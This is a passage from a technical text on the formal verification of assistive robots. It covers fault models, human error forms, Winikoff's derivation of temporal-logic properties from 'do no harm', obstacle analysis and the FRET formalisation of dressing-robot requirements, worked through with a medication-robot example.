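Risk factors can also constrain each other. In the example, the arm can collide harshly with the operator only after exactly two of three listed causes have occurred. Such a rule is more specific than a limit on the number of faults, and it keeps the model small. In the largest model of the study, 12,079 unsafe states correspond to only 122 combinations of phases. But each rule adds an assumption. Gleirscher and Calinescu expect such rules to come from an earlier hazard analysis, and if one cause alone can in fact lead to a collision, the checker will not find that collision.

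They also give templates for properties that an engineer can fill in for each hazard. Three of them, slightly adapted, ask the following about a hazard *h*:

| Question | Formula |
|---|---|
| Can the hazard occur? | EF *h* |
| Does the controller detect it at once? | AG(*h* → AX *detected*) |
| Does the controller handle it and return to normal? | AG(*h* → AF(*mitigated* ∧ AF *inactive*)) |

X means "in the next state", like ○. Proving that a hazard can occur rules out the possibility that the other two formulas hold only because *h* never arises in the model.

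The published formulas for detection and handling begin with AF instead of AG, so they only require the condition to hold at some point. A run satisfies them if the hazard is absent at even one moment, which is why the table uses AG. In the published detection formula, *h* stands for the sensor's report, so the formula tests whether the controller reacts to its sensor, and a controller with a blind range finder would pass. If *h* stood for the operator's real position, the same controller would fail.

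Gleirscher and Calinescu calculated how likely each generated controller was to prevent an accident once its sensors had registered a hazard. This probability most often reached 100% when they optimised only for costs attached to the controller's own actions. They attribute this to the controller usually being much faster than the operator, so the result depends on an assumption about speed as well as on the list of faults. A later article, *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and Douthwaite, 2022), also covers testing of the control software.

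### People who do not follow the plan

The fault model has to include human actions, such as an operator walking up to a running welder, as well as defective parts. People in homes and hospitals are even less predictable, because nobody has trained them to work with a robot. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues modelled people whom a mobile robot guides, follows or brings things to in *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios*. Each person tires while walking, recovers while resting, and may start or stop at random, which they call free will. To keep the model manageable, they let people choose when to walk but not where.

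The group later added a classification of human error by Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher. It sorts errors into eight visible forms, regardless of the thought process behind them. This suits a fault model, which only has to specify a fault's immediate effect. The table applies the eight forms to the medication robot.

| Form of error | Example with the 08:00 dose | In the group's model? |
|---|---|---|
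| Repetition | The patient takes the dose twice | No |
| Reversal | She takes drug B in the morning and drug A in the evening | Yes |
| Omission | She leaves the tablet in the tray | Yes |
| Delay | She takes it at 11:00 | Yes |
| Premature action | She takes it at 06:00 | Yes |
| Replacement | She takes an equivalent tablet from a spare packet | No |
| Insertion | She makes tea first and then takes the tablet | Yes |
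| Intrusion | She drops the tablet down the sink | Yes |

The group left out repetition because a person who is already walking cannot start walking again, and replacement because its model contained no interchangeable actions. Both exclusions make sense for people crossing a hospital corridor, but for medicines they would remove the two errors most likely to cause a double dose. A team that borrows an error model from another task should therefore check what it excludes before using it.

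To measure the effect of errors, the group simulated many runs and estimated how often the robot finished its job in time, with a margin of error of five percentage points. In one scenario, the robot takes a patient to a waiting room, helps a doctor fetch equipment and then brings the patient to the treatment room. With ordinary error rates, it finished within 700 seconds in about 80% of runs. This fell to about 55% if the patient was inattentive and often ignored instructions, and to about 25% if the patient was prone to a sudden health problem such as fainting. The doctor's inexperience with robots made no difference here, because she walks much faster than the robot and rarely gets too close to it. In another scenario, where a doctor works right beside the robot, the same inexperience cut the success rate by more than 70%.

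The group chose the error rates arbitrarily because it had no data on real behaviour. The percentages therefore show which errors matter most within the model, but they do not predict what would happen in a hospital.

The model of ignored instructions also assumes that the patient's response to each instruction is independent of her earlier responses. If she has an 80% chance of responding to a reminder, the probability that she ignores three in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But a patient who has taken out her hearing aid will miss all three. Exhaustive model checking avoids this mistake if the model allows the patient to ignore any number of reminders. Under that assumption, a robot can guarantee only that it offers the dose and alerts someone, not that she takes the dose.

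Modelling human errors can also uncover gaps in the hazard analysis. *Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Coll. Robotic App* reports that a model of operators' mistakes helped to detect previously unrecognised hazardous situations.

### A fault model for the medication robot

The fault model for the example robot contains four faults. The patient's choices belong instead to the environment model, which allows her to take a tablet, leave it or come back later at any time.

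| Fault | Can start | Lasts until | Immediate effect | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed dispenser (J) | On any turn | The carer frees the outlet | The tablet stays inside | "Turn completed" |
| Stale prescription (P) | When the doctor changes the prescription and the update gets lost | The next successful update | The robot follows the old prescription | A record that looks valid |
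| Wrong clock (C) | After a power cut | Someone resets the clock | The robot issues doses three hours early | A time that looks valid |
| False "taken" reading (T) | On any camera reading | The next reading | The robot logs an untaken dose as taken | "Taken" |

In every row, the program receives input that looks normal. It can detect a fault only by comparing two sources, such as the motor's signal with the camera's result, or its own clock with the time on the carer's phone.

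With n faults and a limit of k at a time, the number of possible combinations is the number of ways to choose none, one, two and so on up to k of them. For four faults this gives:

| Limit | Combinations | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, J, P, C, T | 5 |
| 2 | Also JP, JC, JT, PC, PT, CT | 11 |
| 4 | Also JPC, JPT, JCT, PCT, JPCT | 16 |

The number of combinations grows quickly as faults are added. Ten faults have 11 combinations if at most one can occur, 56 if at most two can, and 1,024 without a limit. Timing increases the number further. If each of the four faults could start in any of the four states of the morning in the earlier LTL example and then last, or not start at all, there would be 5⁴ = 625 histories. A model checker can handle this because it merges histories that reach the same state, but each additional fault still makes the search larger.

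The property "whenever the dispenser turns and no tablet comes out, the robot later messages the carer" holds under a limit of one fault, assuming that the data link works and that nobody opens the dispenser before the program reads the camera. The program reads the camera after every release and messages the carer if the patient has taken nothing. After a jam, the camera cannot also fail, so it correctly reports that the patient has taken nothing, and the robot sends the message.

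Under a limit of two faults, the checker finds a counterexample. The tablet jams at 08:00, the motor reports success, the camera reports "taken", and the robot closes the entry for drug A without contacting anyone. JT is the only one of the 11 combinations that breaks the property. Without a limit, four of the 16 combinations break it, and all four contain both J and T. A sensor in the tray would help because it could reveal a jam even when the camera is wrong.

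How long a fault lasts also matters. In the table, a false reading lasts only until the next reading, but that one may also be false. The checker will therefore reject a repair that adds a second reading, which would be enough if the camera could never be wrong twice in a row.

### Missing faults and common causes

The four faults cover only two of the five rows in the guide-word table, the jam and the fast clock. The model leaves out the power cut that stops the robot and the carer who puts drug B in drug A's compartment. It also leaves out the opposite camera error, in which the patient has swallowed the tablet but the software reports that she has not. In the table, that error leads to a double dose, so a proof under this fault model that the robot never causes a double dose would mean little. A team should be able to trace every row of the hazard table to a fault, to something the environment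 model allows, or to a written reason for leaving it out.

A limit on simultaneous faults is convincing only if the faults have separate causes. A power cut can set the clock wrong and also make the robot miss a change to the prescription, so a single event produces the combination PC. A check limited to one fault would miss this combination. Adding a transition that activates both faults together, and counting causes instead of faults, solves the problem. A limit of one cause then allows six combinations instead of five.

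A single cause can produce a fault and disable its safeguard at the same time. Steam in a small kitchen could make tablets swell and stick while also misting up the camera, and that combination defeats the alarm. A dead data link would lose the prescription update and block every message to the carer, but the model includes only the lost update. Engineers have to look for such shared causes in the wiring, the software and the home, because the model checker assumes the limit holds.

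### Problems that are not faults in the model

Some causes of harm cannot be represented by a fault variable. If the requirements leave out prescription changes, as in the earlier example of the stopped drug, the robot does not deviate from the correct model. The checker can detect the problem only if someone writes a property that does not come from those requirements, such as one about the doctor's current instructions.

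Other problems arise even when every part works, such as the double dose in the STPA example, where the carer has already given the patient a tablet. The carer's action belongs in the environment model, where it can happen on any day and alongside any fault. A modeller could instead call it a fault, much as the submarine study did with an obstacle in the vehicle's path, so that the injection tool can handle it. But it would then count towards the limit on faults. With k = 1, the check would not cover a carer's action and a wrong clock on the same morning. Checking that the robot is correct "in the absence of faults" would also cover only patients whom nobody else looks after.

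The camera on a dark winter morning falls between the two. Nothing in it has broken, but its software may not have been trained on images that dim. The modeller can describe the effect by allowing false readings whenever the room is dark, without deciding what counts as the defect. This works only for conditions that somebody has thought of. If the patient starts taking her tablets in another room, out of the camera's view, this fault model doesn't cover what the software will report.

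## Deriving properties from the principle "do no harm"

The hazard table and the fault model describe how the medication robot can go wrong, but neither contains a formula that a model checker could test. In 2019, Winikoff sketched a procedure for deriving such formulas. A designer supposes that the robot has violated the principle "do not harm people" and keeps asking how that could have happened until the answers can be written in temporal logic.

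Winikoff begins with a principle because a robot's goals are not equally important. The home care robot in his example, based on the Care-O-bot, also checks whether the fridge door is open. Forgetting to close the fridge does little damage, but forgetting to take a tablet may do a lot. *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, an earlier verification of the same robot, used four sample properties based on the system's requirements.

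### The inputs and the loop

The principles, which Winikoff calls tenets, stay in ordinary English. He does not believe that anyone can usefully formalise "do no harm" directly. The procedure needs a tenet, a goal tree and some domain knowledge.

The goal tree comes from the robot's design. It divides each goal into subgoals, which either achieve it together (AND) or are alternatives (OR). Designers extend the tree upwards by asking "why?" and downwards by asking "how?".

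Domain knowledge consists of facts about people and homes, written as definitions or implications. For example, "enough food" means three meals a day, and "enough drink" means about 1.2 litres a day. Two rules concern reminders for an activity X:

(1) □(remind(X) → do(X))

(2) □(¬remind(X) → ¬do(X))

Under rule 1, a person who gets a reminder always does X, and under rule 2, a person who gets no reminder never does. Winikoff admits that both rules are too strong, because a reminder only makes a person more likely to remember, but he uses them to keep the example simple.

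The designer uses these inputs to build a refinement tree. Its root is the violated tenet, here "harm". Every node describes a set of behaviours, and any behaviour that fits a child must also fit its parent. "Fewer than three meals a day" can therefore be a child of "not enough food". Winikoff counts putting someone at risk as harm if the robot could not then prevent the injury, even if no injury occurs. Some nodes are therefore close to hazards in the sense used so far.

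The designer picks a leaf that is still in English and takes the first of these steps that is possible:

1. Write the leaf as a formula.
2. Refine it with existing domain knowledge.
3. Refine it with the goal tree.
4. Add a missing goal to the goal tree.
5. Collect new domain knowledge by asking "how can this occur?" or "what does this mean?"

The loop ends when every leaf is a formula. The designer then negates the leaves to get the properties to check. Domain knowledge takes precedence over the goal tree because it describes the problem, while the goal tree describes one solution.

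Refining a node means replacing it with something that implies it. For example, rule 2 allows "she does not eat lunch" to be replaced with "nobody reminds her to eat lunch". The goal tree is harder to use in this way because it shows that monitoring the person and accompanying her will together keep her safe, while the refinement tree is about failures. To conclude that she is unsafe because nobody accompanies her, the designer has to know that accompanying her is necessary, and a goal tree normally records only what is sufficient. A neighbour might walk with her instead. The designer therefore has to decide for each goal whether its subgoals are necessary. In the example, Winikoff assumes that they are for "monitor", "keep safe" and "do not harm".

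### From "harm" to eight formulas

The original goal tree places "keep healthy" and "keep safe" under a broader goal, "support". It has no "do not harm" goal, so the designer inserts one between "support" and the other two (step 4). The root "harm" then splits into "not kept healthy" and "not kept safe".

For the health branch, the designer notes that health requires enough food, enough drink and the correct medication, which gives three nodes: "not enough food", "not enough drink" and "no/wrong medication". The designer then uses the definition of enough food to refine the first node into a missed breakfast, lunch or dinner, and rule 2 to refine a missed meal into a missing reminder. The safety branch covers two cases, in which the person leaves the house unaccompanied or nobody monitors them. Monitoring covers sudden emergencies and gradual deterioration.

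After negation, Winikoff has eight formulas, three of them for meals. The table lightly rewrites the one about drinking.

| Subject | Property |
|---|---|
| Breakfast, lunch and dinner | □(time(X) → (eating(X) ∨ ○remind(X))) |
| Drink | □(more than 2 hours since the last drink → (reminded in the last 15 minutes ∨ ○remind(drink))) |
| Medication | □((issued(M) ∧ prescribed(M′)) → M = M′) |
| Leaving the house | □(leave → (follow ∨ inform)) |
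| Emergency | □(emergency → alerted) |
| Deterioration | □(deteriorated → alerted) |

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The fourth row requires the robot either to follow the person out of the house or to inform someone else who can take over.

These formulas are precise enough for a checker, and they also expose mistakes that are hard to see in the English version. If the patient has her last drink at 23:00, the second formula requires a reminder every 15 minutes from 01:00 until she drinks, because it has no exception for sleep. It also doesn't account for how much she drinks. If she takes a 20 ml sip every two hours from 07:00 to 21:00, she drinks 160 ml, far below 1.2 litres, but the formula requires no reminders during that time.

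The node in the medication branch is labelled "no/wrong medication", but the only formula concerns wrong medication. No formula covers a missing dose or reminders to take medicine, although Winikoff mentions such reminders in his introduction and they are one of the robot's main tasks.

### Necessary and sufficient properties

Let H stand for harm and L₁, …, Lₙ for the leaves. Each child implies its parent, so following the branches upwards gives Lᵢ → H for every leaf, which is equivalent to ¬H → ¬Lᵢ. A robot that does no harm therefore has every derived property ¬Lᵢ.

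A manufacturer wants the opposite direction, from the properties to the absence of harm. This holds only if the leaves cover every violation of the tenet:

H → (L₁ ∨ … ∨ Lₙ)

Winikoff wants to find all the ways of violating a tenet, so he gives a test for each split of a node into children. The children N₁, …, Nᵢ of a node N are complete when (¬N₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Nᵢ) → ¬N. If every split in the tree passes, ruling out all the leaves rules out the root. If a split fails, the patient may still come to harm in a way that the split left out, even if the checker proves every property below it.

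The designer cannot check this condition formally, because the nodes are still in English at this stage, and can only ask whether the original node would have to be false if all its children were false. Winikoff asks this about his own health branch and finds that food, drink and medication are not enough, since health also depends on exercise, companionship and a sense of meaning. He says a designer could add these but leaves them out of his tree, so by his own test his eight formulas do not cover "do not harm".

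Definitions pass the test automatically. If "not enough food" means "fewer than three meals a day", there is no other way of getting too little food. But the definition itself may be inadequate. As Winikoff acknowledges, three slices of toast would count as three meals unless somebody specifies what a meal contains.

### Reminders that the patient ignores

The most serious gap in the example is in the step from actions to reminders. The parent node is "she does not eat lunch" and the child is "nobody reminds her to eat lunch". The child implies the parent if a person never eats without a reminder, which is rule 2. Coverage requires the negated child to imply the negated parent, so a person who gets a reminder must always eat. That is rule 1, which Winikoff introduces with the warning that reminders do not guarantee compliance.

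The same reasoning applies to a medicine reminder. Let *outstanding* mean that the 08:00 dose is due and the patient has not taken it. A property modelled on the one for meals would be

□(outstanding → ○remind)

Suppose the robot issues reminders at 08:01, 08:02 and every minute after that, and the patient ignores them all. The formula is true in every state, because another reminder always follows. A model checker would therefore correctly report that the robot has the property, even though *Outstanding* stays true forever and the patient goes untreated.

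Both rules are false, but the consequences differ. If rule 2 is false, the properties are stricter than they need to be. A patient who remembers lunch ten minutes late comes to no harm, but a robot that did not remind her at noon fails the check, and whoever investigates finds a false alarm. If rule 1 is false, the robot passes the check and nobody investigates. A designer who has to simplify should therefore be much more careful with the rules that support coverage than with those that support refinement.

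### Obstacle analysis

Winikoff took part of his method from a paper published in 2000. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, start from a goal that is already a formula and derive the conditions under which it fails, which they call obstacles. Given a goal G and a set of known facts about the domain, an assertion O is an obstacle if it meets two conditions:

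- O and the domain facts together imply ¬G.
- O does not contradict the domain facts.

Winikoff's procedure has a counterpart to the first condition but does not state the second. Without the second condition, a designer may add a leaf that can never occur, such as "the robot releases drug A from an empty compartment". The leaf's negation holds trivially, so proving it adds a property to the list without making anyone safer.

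Van Lamsweerde and Letier also distinguish requirements from assumptions, which the reminder rules mix up. A requirement is a goal that the software can achieve by itself. An assumption is a goal that depends on something outside the software, such as a person, and that generally nobody can enforce. One of their examples is based on a real aircraft incident. The pilots need reverse thrust whenever the plane is moving along the runway. The requirement is that the software enables it when the wheels are turning, and the designers assume that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving along the runway. On a wet runway, the plane can aquaplane, moving while its wheels stand still. The software then meets its requirement, but the crew has no reverse thrust.

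"Remind her when a dose is outstanding" is likewise a requirement, and "she takes the dose when reminded" is an assumption. If rule 1 is written down as an assumption, the designers know to challenge it rather than rely on it as fact.

Their method of attack is to negate the goal and look for conditions without which it cannot succeed. For the 08:00 dose, the goal is □(outstanding → ◇taken), and its negation is ◇(outstanding ∧ □¬taken), which means that at some point a dose is outstanding and the patient never takes it. Suppose she takes the tablet exactly when it is in the tray and she is ready to swallow it. One of the paper's patterns, proved correct with a verification tool, then gives three obstacles:

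| Obstacle | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet never reaches the tray | ◇(outstanding ∧ □¬tray) | The dispenser jams |
| The patient is never ready | ◇(outstanding ∧ □¬ready) | She refuses the drug |
| Both happen, but never together | ◇(outstanding ∧ ◇tray ∧ ◇ready ∧ □¬(tray ∧ ready)) | The robot withdraws the tablet at 09:00 and she gets up at 09:30 |

The pattern produces the third case mechanically, but an analyst working from intuition could easily miss it because the dispenser works and the patient is willing.

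The list of three obstacles is complete only if the supposed fact about when she takes the tablet is true. If she is ready, picks up the tablet and drops it down the sink, that supposed fact is false and the list has a gap. Van Lamsweerde and Letier make the same point about the aircraft. They derive three obstacles to the assumption about the wheels: the wheels are not out, they are blocked, or the plane is aquaplaning. Whether that list is complete depends on knowing that the wheels always turn when none of these holds.

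Their paper also offers ways to deal with an obstacle once someone has found it. One is to give the task to a different agent, so that a nurse gives the drug instead of the robot. Another is to guarantee a weaker goal if the original one fails. In the paper's example, a person who cannot come to a meeting at the last minute must at least send an excuse. The equivalent for the robot would be

□(outstanding → ◇(taken ∨ carer informed))

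If she ignores every reminder, the robot now passes the check only by informing the carer.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier would probably disagree with Winikoff's choice to start from "harm". They recommend deriving obstacles from the most specific goals, those a single agent can achieve, because obstacles to a high-level goal are vague and need a lot of refinement. They find it much easier to refine what people want than what they do not want. Their advice works well once someone has written the right specific goals, but it does not protect against a missing goal. The two methods are more useful together. Designers can use the tenet to find out which goals matter, then use obstacle analysis to examine the resulting formulas. Winikoff himself suggests using obstacles to explore the assumptions behind his properties.

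Obstacle analysis has been tested more realistically than Winikoff's procedure. Van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed the goals of the London Ambulance Service's dispatching system, which failed twice in the autumn of 1992, and derived obstacles to those goals. The obstacles covered the problems that had occurred during the failures and many others that could have occurred. However, the researchers worked from the official inquiry's report, so they already knew how the system had failed. The result shows that the method can express such failures, but it is weaker evidence that a team would have found them in advance.

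Part of the work can be automated. In *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues combined a model checker with a program that learns rules from examples. Their introductory example is a train that must stop at a stop signal. The model checker produces one behaviour in which the train fails to stop and one in which it stops correctly. The learning program then finds a condition present in the failure and absent from the success, such as "the driver does not respond". Once an engineer accepts this obstacle, the tool excludes that case from the next round, which yields "the signal is not visible". The process repeats until the model checker finds no more failures.

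The unresponsive driver is closely analogous to the patient who ignores reminders. The tool found this obstacle because an engineer had stated that a train stops only if its driver responds. Alrajeh and colleagues guarantee a complete set of obstacles only relative to such statements. For the ambulance system, their tool found all the obstacles that the earlier paper had derived by hand. It also found others, including some related to incorrect ambulance allocation, which the inquiry had reported as a problem. These results are good evidence for automating the derivation, but the tool cannot help with the top of Winikoff's tree because it needs a formal goal to start from.

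### The medication formula with two drugs

Winikoff's medication formula has a different problem, which has nothing to do with the patient's behaviour:

□((issued(M) ∧ prescribed(M′)) → M = M′)

M and M′ stand for any medicines, so the formula must hold for every pair. The example patient is prescribed drugs A and B. At 08:00 the robot correctly issues drug A.

| M | M′ | issued(M) | prescribed(M′) | M = M′ | Result |
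|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | true | true | true | true |
| A | B | true | true | false | **false** |
| B | A | false | true | false | true |
| B | B | false | true | true | true |

In the second row, the robot has issued A while B is on the prescription, and A is not B. The formula is therefore false, although the robot has done nothing wrong. It would also be false if the robot issued B instead. While the patient has two prescriptions, the robot can satisfy the formula only by issuing nothing.

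If the doctor stops both drugs, no medicine is on the prescription, so the left side of the implication is never true and the robot may issue any medicine without violating the formula. The formula works as intended only when the patient has exactly one prescription.

Reading prescribed(M′) as "the medicine prescribed for this moment" repairs the formula only when exactly one drug is due. At 08:00 that is drug A, so the correct issue passes. But many patients take several tablets at breakfast, and the formula fails again when two drugs are due together. A robot that hands out drug B at 03:00 also passes the check, because nothing is due at that hour.

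Each error violates one of the two conditions on the tree. If the patient has two prescriptions, the leaf is true even when she receives the right drug, so it does not imply its parent. If she has none, she can receive a drug that the doctor has stopped while the leaf is false, so the leaf does not cover its parent. These errors are easy to miss because the English phrase "issued ≠ prescribed" suggests a single drug on each side.

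A natural repair is to require that whatever the robot issues is on the prescription:

□(issued(M) → prescribed(M))

This accepts the correct issue of drug A and forbids any issue when the prescription is empty. But the robot can still satisfy it in several ways that harm the patient:

- It never issues anything.
- It issues drug A twice in one morning.
- It issues drug B at 08:00 instead of 20:00.
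- It issues 10 mg of drug A instead of 5 mg.

Winikoff mentions that some programs might store more detail, such as medicationIssued(M, P, D, T), which records the medicine, patient, day and time. A designer could use this version to write a formula that rules out issuing medication at the wrong time. It still omits the dose, and neither version requires the robot to issue any medication.

### Finding the gaps with a fault model

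The list above came from thinking about what the formula leaves out, a method that depends on the analyst's imagination. A fault model makes the search more systematic. For each fault, the analyst asks whether the patient can come to harm while every derived formula remains true. If so, either a property is missing or an existing one refers to the wrong thing.

The table below lists the four faults of the example's fault model, then one from the guide-word table and a new one. The repaired formula holds in every row.

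| Fault | What the robot has stored | What happens to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed dispenser | Drug A issued; A on the prescription | She gets no tablet |
| Stale prescription | Drug A issued; A on the prescription | She takes a drug that the doctor has stopped |
| Wrong clock | Drug A issued at 08:00; A on the prescription | The tablet arrives at 05:00 |
| False "taken" reading | Drug A issued and taken; A on the prescription | The tablet stays in the tray |
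| False "not taken" reading | Drug A issued twice; A on the prescription | She takes a double dose |
| Two tablets stuck together | Drug A issued; A on the prescription | She takes 10 mg instead of 5 mg |

The jam and the false "taken" reading show that nothing forbids omission. The wrong clock shows that nothing specifies the time, the false "not taken" reading that nothing limits repetition, and the stuck tablets that nothing specifies the dose. The last two faults were not in the original fault model, so testing with only its four faults would have revealed two of these four gaps. A fault model based on an incomplete hazard analysis can therefore miss gaps in the properties.

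The formula compares two things that the robot has stored, so if the stored prescription is out of date, the comparison succeeds and the patient takes the wrong drug. This problem was not on the list. Winikoff advises designers to write formulas in this way, using the predicates that the program provides, such as its beliefs. The jam has a similar effect, because the log records *issued* as true when the drug has not reached the tray. Adding more conditions on the robot's beliefs would not solve this, because at least one side of the formula has to refer to the world outside the program.

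The example program messages the carer after a jam if the camera works, but none of the derived properties require it to. A programmer could remove the message in a later version and the robot would still pass every check.

A fault model has an obvious place in Winikoff's procedure, although he does not mention one. When a designer reaches the node "no medication" and asks "how can this occur?", each relevant fault is an answer. The leaf has to combine the fault with a failure to respond, for example "the dispenser jams and nobody informs the carer". Its negation requires the robot to react to a jam, which it can do if it has a way of noticing one. A fault alone cannot be a leaf, because the negation of "the dispenser jams" is "the dispenser never jams", which no program can guarantee.

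### The Dagstuhl seminar and the open questions

Winikoff presented the idea in March 2019 at a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. His talk, listed as "Towards deriving phi" in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl 19112 Schedule*, was on the Monday, and his note is dated the next day. Neither the talk titles nor the summary in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Engineering Reliable Multiagent Systems* (2019) mentions a fault model. The closest title is Viviana Mascardi's "Threat-oriented engineering of autonomous systems".

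One of the seminar's working groups proposed a different way to identify properties, focusing on autonomous systems that replace people in regulated work. According to Schloss Dagstuhl, the group suggested deriving properties from the licences that people need for such work, the way examiners assess their skills, the relevant laws, and the abilities that everyone takes for granted. The group also separated a "regulatory" layer, which handles normal behaviour under the rules, from an "ethical" layer, which handles situations where breaking a rule is justified.

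For the medication robot, the method would start from the training of care workers who hand out medicines. That training presumably covers dose and time, so the group's method might have avoided two of the gaps in Winikoff's formula. The abilities taken for granted in care workers may be even more useful. A care worker who finds a white tablet in a compartment that held pink ones yesterday will probably stop and check, although no examiner would think to test for this. A robot without a camera on its compartments would release the tablet because it couldn't detect the change.

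Winikoff calls his procedure an early sketch. He asks whether other designers can use it in practice and whether it works for other examples, including larger and more complicated ones. He also asks how effective it is at finding the important properties and how tools can support it. He leaves open how to include probabilities, how to rank tenets, and what to do when goals conflict, for instance if the user tells the robot to stop reminding her to drink.

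The question about tools has the best partial answer, which comes from work that predates the question. Programs by Alrajeh and colleagues can search for obstacles once a designer has written the goal and the domain facts formally. The designer still works through the English part of the tree by hand, deciding there what counts as harm.

There is little evidence on the other three questions. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which other designers apply the procedure to a new system. Winikoff and five other seminar participants later wrote about certification, in work that Fisher, Schlingloff and colleagues (2021) outline in *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*. The MammoBot team derived requirements for a real prototype, but not from a tenet.

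A small trial could be useful. Two teams could separately derive properties for the same robot, and a third could compare both sets with a hazard list made by another method. If the teams produced very different formulas, or both overlooked the same serious hazard, that would be a strong reason not to rely on the procedure alone.

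## Writing hazard-derived requirements in temporal logic

Winikoff's procedure derives formulas from a principle. A team that already has a hazard analysis can instead translate its recommendations into formulas one by one. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues did this in *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) for a robot that helps people get dressed. A NASA tool produced the logic automatically, so they spent most of their effort deciding what each requirement meant.

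### The dressing robot and the language FRETISH

The robot finds a garment, prepares it, waits for the user to approach and helps her arm into the sleeve. Daniel Delgado Bellamy and colleagues analysed its hazards in 2021 and labelled each record with a letter. S and C records describe human errors, with S for those at a particular stage of dressing and C for those that can happen at any stage. R records come from applying the SHARD guide words to the robot's behaviour. Another team later used these records to write 146 requirements in ordinary English and sorted them into six categories, including safety and communication.

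Chakraborty and colleagues rewrote the requirements in FRETISH, a restricted form of English that NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) can translate into temporal logic. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes FRETISH's seven fields, of which only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory.

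| Field | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The mode in which the requirement applies | in detectionMode |
| Condition | What triggers the response | upon loss_of_user_tracking |
| Component | The part of the system responsible | Robot |
| "shall" | That the sentence is a requirement | shall |
| Probability | How likely the response must be | with probability ≥ 0.9 |
| Timing | When the response must hold | within 30 seconds |
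| Response | What must be true | satisfy motion_stopped |

Small differences in wording change the logic. "Upon" triggers the response only when the condition becomes true, whereas "whenever" triggers it at every moment the condition is true. If the writer gives no timing, FRET assumes "eventually".

FRET builds each formula from one piece per field. For a response R, the timing "immediately" becomes R itself, and "within N" becomes "R now or in one of the next N steps". "Before S" requires S to stay false up to and including the first moment when R is true, or forever if R never becomes true.

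Mavridou and colleagues proved that the translation always produces a well-formed formula, and tested its meaning on more than 7,000 randomly generated models. The tests uncovered an easily missed mistake in an early version, where a requirement limited to a certain mode had no effect if the system never left that mode. The translation is therefore fairly trustworthy, but it cannot ensure that the engineer chose the right sentence. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes temporal requirements as full of semantic subtleties, which is why FRET also has a simulator and explains each requirement in words and diagrams.

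### How 146 requirements became 117

The 146 English requirements became 117 unique FRETISH requirements, because the team split some and merged others. The recommendation for record S17, which concerns a user who obstructs the robot's path, is to track the user's position, alert her at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop. This leaves open whether the robot needs all of these. The team wrote three separate requirements. The first, S17_a, requires the robot to pause and remind the user to keep still when it detects a potential collision. Record S11, from a different stage of dressing, led to the same sentence, so the two count as one unique requirement. The team kept both records so that anyone changing the requirement can see which hazards it covers.

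Merging requirements can also hide a difference between them. Under C05_a, the robot must listen for the user's speech while it gives audio feedback, and under C05_b, it must stop the feedback when she speaks. Both became the same FRETISH sentence, under which the robot stops the feedback once it has detected speech. A robot that switches off its microphone while talking never detects speech, so it satisfies the sentence but violates C05_a. Chakraborty and colleagues noticed this and warn against treating identical formulas as identical requirements.

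The work took ten weeks. A specialist in robot-assisted dressing reviewed all 146 requirements beforehand and spent about ten hours answering the researchers' questions. That specialist and a FRET expert then checked every formalised requirement. Nobody recorded how many points needed clarification or how the answers changed the formulas, so the number of mistakes the experts prevented is unknown. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), a study of an aircraft engine controller, also found that contradictions and ambiguities slowed formalisation. Its industrial partner still valued FRET because "it forces you to think about the actual meaning" of a requirement.

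The dressing robot's requirement R42 is contained in another, R88, so an engineer who later edits R42 may also have to edit R88. FRET lets users link a parent requirement to its children, but *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?* (2022) points out that these links have no logical effect.

The timing field shows what kind of behaviour the hazards call for:

| Timing | Unique requirements |
|---|---|
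| immediately | 44 |
| before | 38 |
| always | 15 |
| within | 10 |
| none given | 4 |
| eventually | 3 |
| after | 1 |
| never | 1 |
| at the first timepoint | 1 |

"Immediately" and "before" account for 70.1% of the total. In the four earlier case studies reviewed in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), the most common timing options were "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint". The difference makes sense because a machine that touches people has to react to their movements and finish one step before starting another. But the seven requirements with "eventually" or no timing have no deadline, so a runtime monitor could never report a breach of them.

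### Loss of user tracking

Requirement S04_a says that upon loss of user tracking, the robot shall immediately satisfy "motion stopped". With shorter names, FRET's formula is

□((¬lost ∧ ○lost) → ○stopped) ∧ (lost → stopped)

The first part covers a loss during operation and the second a loss at the very start. Suppose the robot loses track of the user at timepoint 2 and does not find her again:

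| Timepoint | lost | stopped | Does the formula require a stop here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | No |
| 2 | true | true | Yes |
| 3 | true | false | No |
| 4 | true | false | No |

The formula is true, even though the arm starts moving again at timepoint 3 while the robot still cannot locate the person it is dressing. "Upon" requires the arm to be stopped only at the moment the robot loses track of the person. If the team had written "whenever", the formula would be □(lost → stopped), which is false at timepoint 3.

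Requirements that use "before" have a similar weakness. Requirement R77 says that correct dressing must come before the robot treats the task as complete. After the robot first dresses the user correctly, the formula no longer constrains it, so on the second day it could treat the task as complete with one sleeve half on. This is harmless if each run of the model covers a single dressing session, but a medication robot runs for months and needs formulas that apply again each day.

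Chakraborty and colleagues also caution that the physical robot can take time to respond even when a requirement uses the word "immediately". The logic divides time into separate points, and "immediately" means at the same point as the trigger. Suppose the program reads its sensors ten times a second, the arm moves at 20 cm per second, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to stop it at a steady rate. If the robot loses sight of the user just after a reading, the arm travels 2 cm before the program can react and another 3 cm while braking. In the model, the loss and the stop can still occur at the same point. A proof of S04_a therefore does not show that those 5 cm of travel are safe, so engineers have to measure the delays and check the distance separately.

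### What justifies 30 seconds or a probability of 0.9

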